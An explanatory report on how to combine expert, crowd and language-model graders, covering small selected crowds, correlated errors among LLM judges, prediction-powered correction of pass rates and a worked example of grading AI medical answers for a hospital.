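A smaller selected crowd has higher average skill, but averaging its forecasts cancels less individual error. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) asked 96 people about five forecasters whose attendance estimates for a film series were typically off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Most thought the average of all five forecasts would be off by 30. If the errors are independent, bell-shaped and average zero, it would typically be off by about 15. The average of the best two forecasts would be off by about 11, and the best forecaster alone by 10.

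The best forecaster wins in this example because we know who that is. Past scores are a less certain way to identify that person. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

An invented example shows how luck affects the number of people to select. Suppose an ordinary grader's error variance is 100, of which 40 is shared with other graders and 60 is individual. A truly skilled grader's is 75, with 30 shared and 45 individual. If scores on the selection test partly reflect luck, the people it picks may have only half that advantage, with a shared variance of 35 and an individual variance of 52.5.

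| Who is averaged | Shared error | Individual error left after averaging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary graders | 40 | 0.6 | 40.6 |
| 1 truly skilled grader | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 5 truly skilled graders | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| 5 graders chosen by the unreliable test | 35 | 10.5 | 45.5 |
| 10 graders chosen by the unreliable test | 35 | 5.3 | 40.3 |

Five truly skilled graders narrowly beat the hundred, but it takes ten if the test is unreliable. If skilled graders had as much shared error as everyone else, no small group of them could beat a very large crowd.

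Mannes and colleagues measured this trade-off in two kinds of data. One was about 31,700 estimates of temperatures, prices and other quantities from laboratory experiments, and the other was about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. They chose people by their accuracy on the latest question or on all earlier ones, and compared the resulting error with that of the average individual:

| Whose judgment was used | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
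|---|---|---|
| Best person on the latest question | 88% | 85% |
| Best person on all earlier questions | 75% | 90% |
| Small groups, chosen by the latest question | 66% | 74% |
| Small groups, chosen by all earlier questions | 58% | 76% |
| Everyone | 63% | 79% |

The figures for small groups are averages for groups of two to ten. In the laboratory data, when the researchers chose people by all their earlier answers, it took two to match the whole crowd and seven to beat it. When they used only the latest question, it took five to match the crowd, and no small group beat it. Among the economists, it took three chosen by their latest forecast to beat the full panel, or six chosen by their longer record. In a 2014 paper covering 90 data sets, the same researchers recommended groups of five.

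People tend to choose too few experts. In another of their experiments, students used forecasts from 11 economists to predict interest rates over 24 periods. Those who could choose any number of economists most often chose two. Using the two best economists from the previous period would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all 11 and 0.47 for the top three. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 forecasts each time.

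Selection also works in much larger crowds. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (2014), studied an online game in which about 2.5 million people picked teams of professional soccer players and earned points for how the players performed in real matches. People's experience and past performance in the game explained 23% of the variation in their scores the next season, but the researchers could still identify smaller groups in advance whose pooled choices beat those of the whole crowd.

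It may be better to select forecasters by how much they improve the group's accuracy than by their individual scores. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2015) measured this contribution for 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events. Weighting those who made a positive contribution worked better than weighting people by their own accuracy. Measuring contribution can give credit to people whose mistakes differ from the rest of the group's.

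### Getting more from a large crowd

A large crowd can close part of the gap if its members' forecasts are combined well. The weighted average in the Good Judgment Project's final season was a version of the method described in Atanasov et al. (2017). For ordinary teams, it used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question and gave more weight to forecasters with good records. The most accurate forecaster got about 16 times as much weight as the median one, so the method itself relied heavily on selecting good forecasters.

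The last step was to *extremise* the average, which means moving it away from 50%:

adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The project used a = 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns an average of 70% into 78%. The adjustment makes sense if people have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds an independent reason to raise their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but the three reasons together justify about 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right, and extremising would make the group overconfident.

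Together, these steps improved the ordinary crowd's score from 0.228 to 0.203, about 40% of the way to the superforecasters' simple average of 0.166. When similar steps were applied to the superforecasters' forecasts, they led by 0.047.

Extremising would be risky for the hospital. If nine students have all learned the same outdated dose, their average might put the chance that an answer is unsafe at 20%, and the formula would lower this to 11%. The hospital should test the adjustment on answers with known verdicts before using it.

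### What carries over to grading

The Brier score is easy to use in grading. The hospital could ask students for the probability that each of its 50 test answers is unsafe, then score these probabilities against the specialists' verdicts. If one student gives a dangerous answer a 51% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 95%, a count of correct judgments would treat them the same, but their Brier scores would be 0.48 and 0.005.

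Selection would probably help the hospital less than it helped the Good Judgment Project. Ordinary forecasters' rankings correlated at about 0.4 from one season to the next. If the hospital's test predicted later performance equally well, and scores followed a bell curve, the top 2% of a very large group would later be about 1 standard deviation better than average, while the top five of eighteen students would be only about 0.46 standard deviations better. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions, but acknowledge that not every setting allows this.

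A good record may also be less useful when the task or the people change. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* mentions a later tournament in which a team including one of the post's authors had a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team of supposed "top forecasters". The hospital should retest the students it selected if it starts grading answers about a new field of medicine.

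Graders also get much less feedback than the project's forecasters, whose scores were updated whenever a question closed. Mellers and colleagues note that intelligence analysts often get none, partly because their forecasts are too vague to score. The hospital could give the students feedback by mixing answers that specialists have already marked into their ordinary work and showing the students the right verdict afterwards.

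Frequent updating has no close equivalent in grading, because the AI's answer doesn't change while a student grades it and no news arrives to settle the grade.

The forecasters could also find much of what they needed in public sources, but the non-experts who tried GPQA did badly even with web access. The hospital's best students might therefore judge ordinary answers as well as a specialist does but still miss a dangerous drug interaction.

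## Panels of language models as graders

The hospital could also replace its students with *language-model judges*, which are language models that grade outputs. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 for 267,246 verdicts on product descriptions, or about a tenth of a cent each. Even at ten times that price, nine models could grade all 500 of the hospital's answers for about $50. The budget would hardly limit the size of the panel, so the hospital would mainly need to know how much each extra model improves the grading.

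### The case for mixed panels

Developers often use one strong model to grade the outputs of others, but models tend to favor their own outputs. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different makers instead. Models from different makers should have different biases and make different mistakes, just as physicians and models missed different diseases in the study by Zöller and colleagues.

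The panel consisted of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In one test, these models and GPT-4 decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows how well their decisions agreed with those of human annotators (kappa):

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
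| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, at roughly a seventh of the price. But the panel barely beat its best member on two sets and did slightly worse than that member on the third. GPT-4's instructions also held it back, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. These results are good evidence that small models can do simple grading, but only weak evidence that pooling them makes the grades more accurate.

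Pooling did reduce favoritism. On one set of multi-step questions, each judge model scored itself more generously than any other judge did. The gap between the panel's scores and human scores was more consistent across models than any single judge's, so the panel was less likely to favor one model over another.

### Mistakes that models share

Mixed panels work best if models from different makers make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time.

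Models from the same company shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the right answer seem to share a mistake.

Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to score other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect.

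Newer judges are more accurate but still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better AI answer in each of 400 pairs. They averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56. Five small models that anyone can download averaged 66%, with an error correlation of 0.20.

Wrong labels could account for part of the higher figure. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of the pairs, every judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Even so, other researchers have found correlated errors between language models and "decision models", a quite different kind of automated judge (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026).

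### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families and labelled 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge labels the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label was the reference standard.

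Kohli compared the panel with simulated judges who had the same individual accuracy but voted independently:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and group, count how often the judge gives each label when the right label is, for example, "contradiction".
3. For each item, draw a label for every judge at random from these frequencies, ignoring what the other judges said.
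4. Take the most common label as the panel's verdict, and repeat the draw 10,000 times.

Because the simulation groups items by difficulty, it already includes some of the correlation that hard items cause among graders' errors. The remaining gap therefore mostly reflects other shared errors.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
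| Accuracy of the simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the actual panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel did no better than its best judge on MNLI and worse on the other two benchmarks. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these answers may be reasonable readings, since 36 of the 51 were on the third of items that people disagreed about most.

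Choosing judges from different makers helped little. The average error correlation was only about 0.05 higher between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, and the pair with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different makers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting judges by accuracy, or using the Dawid and Skene algorithm, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels.

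The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the reference labels to identify that judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

Adding many more judges doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent ones on the same three benchmarks. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with weaker models whose errors overlapped less. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but they chose the swaps by searching thousands of combinations on the same items they used to measure the gain, so some of it may be luck.

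### A panel that beat its best judge

Scarinci and colleagues at Amazon got a different result, although their judges' errors were about as correlated. They created 21 judges by giving each of seven models three differently worded prompts. Each judge read 12,726 AI-generated product descriptions and decided whether the text supported, contradicted or didn't mention a stated detail, such as a laptop stand's color. The error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Yet the panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one.

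Adding models helped more than adding prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

The reference standard favored the panel. The program that generated each description also labeled it, and the researchers accepted this label without review if the panel agreed, which happened 88.9% of the time. An expert decided the remaining cases. An expert also checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12, which implies that the panel was wrong about roughly another 2.1% of all descriptions.

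Correcting for this lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. The best judge's score would also change, but that judge could catch up only by being right on about three-quarters of the panel's extra errors. This is unlikely, because the panel is wrong only when most of its judges are. The panel probably did beat every judge, but perhaps by only one or two points.

### Why both results can hold

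The effective number depends on how often two judges are wrong on the same answer, but a majority vote fails only when more than half of the panel is wrong on the same answer. In a hypothetical example, two panels have three judges each, and every judge marks 100 answers "safe" or "unsafe". Each judge makes 12 errors, and each pair on a panel shares 6 of those errors.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
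| How the errors overlap | All three judges are wrong about the same 6 answers, and each is wrong alone about 6 more | Each pair of judges shares 6 errors on answers that the third judge gets right |
| Error correlation | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Effective number of judges | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 94% | 82% |

Panels A and B have the same effective number of judges, but panel A is more accurate than its best judge and panel B is less accurate than its worst.

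In both studies, the best judge was about four percentage points more accurate than the average judge. Voting removed about 60% of the average judge's errors on the product descriptions but only 14% on MNLI, where most of the panel usually made the same error. The favorable reference standard explains some of this difference. The judges also averaged 88.0% accuracy on the product descriptions, compared with 67.5% on MNLI, so there were fewer items that most of them could get wrong.

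A panel with a higher effective number of independent judges can even be less accurate. The three newest judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and the five small models raised the effective number to 3.8 and lowered accuracy to 91.5%.

The hospital should therefore compare the panel's verdicts and each judge's verdicts with specialists' marks on the same answers. Its 50 test answers would be too few, because each answer changes the score by two percentage points, about as much as the difference the hospital wants to measure.

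The effective number is still a useful warning against treating every vote as separate evidence. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred the better answers. A test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant preference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

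### Models compared with experts and crowdworkers

A panel of models may grade better than the people the hospital can afford, even if it adds little to its best member. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, three models and a group of crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 kinds of question, such as how far the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

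The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and that median rating. Agreeing with the median of three experts is easier than agreeing with one of them, so the model may not quite have matched an expert. The crowdworkers had the same advantage and still agreed much less with the experts. They gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap.

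A model can have a high median and still perform poorly on the mistakes that matter most. The model did badly on one question that resembles the hospital's task. When graders rated how much the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, kappas between experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, but the model's kappa with the experts was only 0.17.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar ordering in 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per task, following the same written instructions given to 13 models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

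On the seven tasks where the students agreed with each other most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61. Every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. The 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts, agreed with the students less than the models did.

Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached nearly the same level. Nakamura and colleagues caution that their study does not compare models with trained expert coders, because the students had no training or practice in these tasks.

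### Specialist errors

This agreement doesn't show that models notice the errors that only specialists see. A grader can usually find the evidence for empathy or negative campaigning in the text itself, but can't tell from the text alone that a dose is outdated. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose models struggled with labels that depend on specialist vocabulary or subtle context.

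A model can also agree closely with a specialist and still miss many unsafe answers. Suppose a specialist marks 50 of the hospital's 500 answers "unsafe", and a model agrees on 475. If the other 25 are all unsafe answers that the model approved, it has missed half of the unsafe answers. Its kappa with the specialist would still be 0.64, higher than the median of 0.60 in the empathy study.

Counting the errors that models find is a better test. In Cecil and Freedman's study of AI-written medical answers, GPT-5 found about two-thirds of the confirmed errors, and a panel of similar models might miss many of the rest. The hospital could check this by having a specialist insert dangerous errors into some answers and counting how many the panel catches.

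## Combining expert and non-expert labels and choosing a panel

A hospital can use both specialists and cheaper graders. If it only wants to know what share of an AI system's answers is safe, it can have students or language models grade a large set of answers and specialists grade a small sample, then use the specialists' marks to correct the average from the larger set. This method doesn't work for deciding which particular answers to send.

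### Correcting a crowd's average

Suppose a crowd passes 80% of 2,000 AI outputs. The crowd and a group of experts also grade another 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd passes | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Crowd fails | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The crowd passes 80% of the shared sample and the experts pass 70%, so the crowd is too lenient by 10 percentage points. The *correction estimator* adds the average gap between experts and crowd to the crowd's result on the large set:

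corrected rate = crowd's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − crowd's rate on the shared sample)

This gives 80% + (70% − 80%), or 70%. The experts' marks alone also give 70%, but the corrected figure is more precise. If the crowd had passed 83% of the 2,000 outputs, the estimate would have been 73%, because the shared sample would seem to contain slightly worse outputs than the full set.

The *standard error* is the typical size of an estimate's random error. To calculate it, score each shared output 1 if only the crowd passes it, −1 if only the experts do and 0 if they agree. They disagree on 12% of the outputs, so the average squared score is 0.12. Subtracting the square of the average score, 0.1², leaves a variance of 0.11. The crowd's verdicts on the large set have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The standard error is therefore:

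√(0.11/200 + 0.16/2,000) = 2.5 percentage points

Each expert mark has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the 200 expert marks alone give a standard error of 3.2 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points without the crowd would take about 333 expert marks.

The crowd's uncorrected 80% looks precise, with a standard error of only 0.9 points, but it is badly wrong. Checking the crowd's agreement with the experts might not reveal the problem, because their kappa on the shared sample is 0.68, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement".

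Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a language-model judge's raw scores. In one demonstration, scores from a real judge with "substantial agreement" showed a difference that looked highly significant but did not exist. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false findings were most common when agreement was almost perfect.

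A hospital that compares two AI models should therefore have specialists grade some answers from each. If students overrate long answers and only one model writes them, a correction measured on the other model's answers would not account for this. The correction moves the students' average to where the specialists' average would be, so it also reproduces any mistakes the specialists share.

### Prediction-powered inference

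Survey statisticians have long called this method the *difference estimator*. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They used a machine-learning model's predictions as the cheap labels but assumed nothing about how the model made them, so the method also works with a crowd's votes. *AutoEval Done Right* applies the same idea to evaluating AI models, using a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of AI-generated ones.

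If the cheap labels are poor, the plain correction can make the estimate worse than using the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies the cheap labels by a weight, which is close to 1 when those labels predict the expert labels well and 0 when they are useless. The best weight in the example is 0.74.

The next table keeps the pass rates at 80% and 70% but varies how often the crowd and the experts disagree. The squared correlation measures how well the crowd's verdicts predict the experts'.

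| Disagreement | Squared correlation | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 12% | 0.50 | 2.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 0.24 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 30% | 0.05 | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 38% | 0 | 4.4 points | 3.2 points |

Once the crowd and the experts disagree on more than about 20% of outputs, the plain correction is less precise than the 200 expert marks alone. The weighted version approaches the experts' 3.2 points as the crowd's verdicts become less informative. In practice the weight has to be estimated, and the estimate can be unreliable when there are few expert marks.

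The squared correlation also indicates roughly how many expert labels the crowd can replace. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number of expert labels needed, provided there are far more non-expert labels than expert ones. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a language-model judge is worth using at 0.4 or above and too poor below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not report a correction based on fewer than 15 human labels.

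Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a language model judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can save more than half of the expert labels. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

A different correction uses the crowd's two error rates. In the example, the crowd passes 98.6% of the outputs that experts pass and 36.7% of those that experts fail. If a share p of all outputs deserves to pass, the crowd should pass 0.986p + 0.367(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to the crowd's actual pass rate of 80% gives a p of 70% again, but the standard error is about 3.5 points, worse than using the experts alone. This correction can still be useful if the shared sample isn't typical. For example, a hospital might deliberately include many dangerous answers in its test, which changes the pass rate but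 not necessarily the crowd's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of correction with the prediction-powered kind.

### How many outputs experts should grade

When the cheap grader marks every output, the best share to send to the expert as well depends on their relative cost and how much they disagree. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive this formula:

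share for the expert = √(k × d / (v − d))

Here k is the cheap grader's cost divided by the expert's, v is the variance of the expert's marks, and d is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks. For pass-or-fail marks, d is the share of outputs on which they disagree. If d is at least v/(1 + k), the expert should grade everything.

Suppose the hospital wants to estimate its AI system's pass rate for $15,000, and the system can produce as many answers as it needs. One student's mark costs $3.33 and a specialist's costs $30, so k is about 0.11. If d is 0.12 and v is 0.21, as in the example, specialists should grade 38% of the answers. The table compares this with other cheap graders, on the assumption that all of them disagree with specialists equally often:

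| Cheap grader | Cost per answer | Share for specialists | Standard error for $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 2.05 points |
| One student | $3.33 | 38% | 2.00 points |
| Three students | $10 | 67% | 2.32 points |
| Nine language models | $0.09 | 6% | 1.62 points |

Adding one student hardly improves the estimate, and adding three makes it worse, because the money would buy more information if spent on specialists. At these rates of disagreement, a student's verdict is worth buying only if it costs less than about 14% of a specialist's. Three students together would probably agree with specialists more often than one does, but the improvement would have to be large enough to justify three times the cost.

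The hospital can also have specialists grade more of the answers that students are likely to misgrade. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, likewise recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where a language-model judge predicts those ratings poorly. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive a formula that makes an output's chance of going to the expert proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between its expert and non-expert ratings, up to a maximum of 100%.

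For example, suppose a quarter of the answers are about drug interactions, and students disagree with specialists on 36% of those and 4% of the routine answers. The square roots of these rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so specialists should grade three times as large a share of the interaction answers, perhaps 30% of them and 10% of the routine answers. This takes the same number of specialist marks as grading 15% of each type, but reduces the standard error by about 12%.

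The hospital must then correct the average for the uneven sampling by counting each gap on a routine answer ten times and each gap on an interaction answer 3.3 times. It could not make this correction if specialists graded whichever answers looked suspicious, because the probability of selecting each answer would be unknown.

### Maven

Meta has evaluated its own models with Maven ("Model And Voter EvaluatioN"), a more elaborate method of combining expert and crowd labels described in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026). Maven handles tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules.

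Maven combines expert labels for some items, crowd labels, and the order in which the evaluated model ranks the items. The ranking helps because neighbouring items tend to be alike. For example, if experts find that most of the posts they check near the top of the ranking break the rules, other posts near the top probably do too. Maven ignores the raw scores behind the ranking, so it doesn't matter whether a model scores most posts near 0 or 1 or spreads its scores evenly.

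These inputs go into a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, a statistical model that gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values and uses what is learned about one quantity to improve the estimates of related ones. It can estimate missing expert labels. Meta can then calculate measures that require more than a simple average of the expert labels, such as the share of rule-breaking posts that a model catches.

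*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Meta system that uses a model's scores to interpret crowd labels. The system extends Dawid and Skene's algorithm by letting each labeler's error rates vary with the score, since people may make more mistakes on borderline posts than on obvious ones. But, like the original algorithm, it has no expert labels to reveal a mistake that most labelers share.

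Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that Maven reduced labelling costs by 42% for one production model. Its estimate of the model's performance was indistinguishable from one based only on expert labels, and just as precise. This is promising evidence from real use, but it is a single result from Maven's own developers, and the saving depends on the crowd's accuracy and cost.

Maven also relies on stronger assumptions than the correction estimator. Maven's estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone, but the correction estimator has no bias relative to the experts if they grade a random sample. A hospital with no statistician would probably be better off with the correction estimator, which is simpler.

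### Average quality and individual answers

A corrected average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the first example, the crowd passes 1,600 of the 2,000 outputs. Based on the shared sample, experts would probably fail about 220 of those. Subtracting 10 points from the pass rate corrects the rate but doesn't identify the 220 outputs. If they are medical answers, the hospital would know that its system often gives unsafe advice but would still send those answers to patients.

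To judge individual answers, the hospital could have specialists review the ones on which students disagree. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* studies this arrangement, in which each item can get several cheap labels before an expert sees it. Bringing in the expert too early wastes the expert's time, but waiting too long can leave wrong labels in place.

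But disagreement among the students won't reveal every dangerous answer. If each student has a 10% chance of spotting a subtle error, all nine will approve the answer 39% of the time, even if they make their mistakes independently. The hospital should also have specialists grade a random sample of the answers that students approved unanimously. This lets it estimate how many errors are getting through, though it catches only the ones in the sample.

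Specialists could also concentrate on the answers where a mistake would matter most. *Mix and Match* (2018) tested this on judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search. Trusted judges graded the highly ranked documents that had the most influence on a search engine's score, and the crowd graded others. The hospital could similarly have specialists read every answer that recommends a dose for a child.

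Expert labels can sometimes improve individual verdicts by changing how the hospital interprets the students' votes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looked for a rare feature in images. When it appeared in 10% of the images, larger crowds missed it more often, because the average person missed it more than half the time. In a second study, the researchers adjusted the crowds' scores to correct for this tendency, and larger crowds then missed the feature less often.

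The hospital could make such an adjustment by requiring fewer objections to reject an answer. If each student objects to 40% of dangerous answers and 5% of safe ones, a majority vote of nine students catches only 27% of the dangerous answers. Rejecting any answer with at least two objections would catch 93% of them and reject 7% of the safe ones. Changing the threshold helps only because students object to dangerous answers more often than to safe ones.

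### A procedure for choosing a panel

The hospital can choose its graders in four steps:

1. Have specialists and students grade the same random sample of answers.
2. Count the answers on which the students' majority is wrong.
3. Find out whether lack of effort or lack of knowledge caused those mistakes.
4. Compare what it would cost to fix the mistakes with what specialists would cost.

The sample needs several graders of each kind. *BayesJudge* (2026) studied three experts and five crowdworkers and found that the two groups made different kinds of mistakes. Crowdworkers tended to call a tie when unsure, while experts' disagreements were more varied. This difference was barely visible with one grader of each kind and became clear only with two experts and four crowdworkers.

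The majority's error rate is more useful than the average student's because it measures the error that remains after pooling the students' labels. If it is low enough for the hospital's purpose, students can grade alone. But a small pilot measures it only roughly. If the majority is wrong on 6 of 50 answers, or 12%, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. The hospital should also count the unsafe answers the majority approves separately from the safe ones it rejects, since only approving an unsafe answer can hurt a patient.

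For each answer the majority got wrong, the hospital can find the cause with the tests described earlier, such as extra time or a second look. It needs specialists only for the kinds of answer that students still get wrong with more time and a drug guide.

Suppose the majority gets 8 of the 50 pilot answers wrong. Students correct three of these on a second look, but the other five all involve drug interactions that they don't understand. The hospital then sends every answer that mentions two or more drugs to a specialist. If 100 of the remaining 450 answers do, the $15,000 could be spent like this:

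| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pilot: three specialists and eighteen students grade 50 answers | $7,500 |
| One specialist grades each of the 100 answers with several drugs | $3,000 |
| Three students grade each of the other 350 answers | $3,500 |
| A specialist rechecks 33 random answers that the students approved | $1,000 |

If the specialist finds nothing wrong in those 33 answers, the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than about 9% of the students' approvals are unsafe, but that may not be reassuring enough for medical advice.

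With only 500 answers, the pilot takes half the budget, so it might be simpler to have one specialist read everything. With 5,000 answers and ten times the budget, the same pilot would take 5%, and the hospital could afford a larger one. Testing graders is therefore most worthwhile when the same kind of grading will continue for a long time.

### Panels for common tasks

An organisation that hasn't yet run a pilot could start with these panels:

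| What graders judge | Panel to try first | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and style | More than ten people from the intended audience | People legitimately differ, and experts' tastes may not match users' | Thin for style |
| Instruction-following | Three to five generalists who pass attention checks and use a checklist | Most errors are visible in the text, so careless misses are the main danger | Thin |
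| Facts that graders can look up | Generalists who must cite a source, with professionals for new or disputed claims | Finding a source can replace prior knowledge, but crowds do worse on recent news from unreliable sites | Mixed |
| Translation | Two or more professional translators, or bilingual people who pass a demanding test | Untested crowds miss errors in meaning when the translation is fluent | Good |
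| Clinical advice | Specialists, plus students who report specific errors for specialists to check | Non-specialists can share the same gap in knowledge, but one correct report can reveal an error | Thin for AI answers |
| Code | Automated tests, then several reviewers with experience of the relevant kind of fault | Tests catch many faults cheaply, and individual reviewers miss different ones | Thin |
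| Proofs | Proof-checking software where possible, and otherwise specialists who can each raise an objection | One real gap invalidates a proof, however many people approve it | Thin |

For preference and style, the number of graders depends on what the organisation wants to measure. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated evaluations with different numbers of items and graders, using real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and other mostly subjective questions. For checking whether a model matched the majority view, grading more items was generally better than adding graders. Capturing the range of opinion often required more than ten graders per item, although about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. Their data didn't include ratings of writing style, so the table's figure is an extrapolation.

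The recommendation for instruction-following is based mainly on what the task requires. Anyone can check whether a reply has 200 words or mentions a required product, but many paid workers in the hotel-description study didn't check carefully. Checking compliance with an instruction such as "follow the current asthma guideline" requires the panel for clinical advice instead.

For facts that graders can look up, a trained program may judge more accurately from the crowd's labels than a simple vote does. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) trained programs to predict experts' verdicts from crowdworkers' truthfulness labels and suggested sending low-confidence cases to human moderators. Such a program needs expert verdicts to learn from, and it could repeat a mistake found in both the crowd's labels and its training examples.

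The evidence on clinical advice is hard to interpret because Cecil and Freedman's study of AI-written medical answers didn't require professionals and students to search for errors in the same way. The case for specialists therefore comes mostly from other tasks, such as reading skin biopsies.

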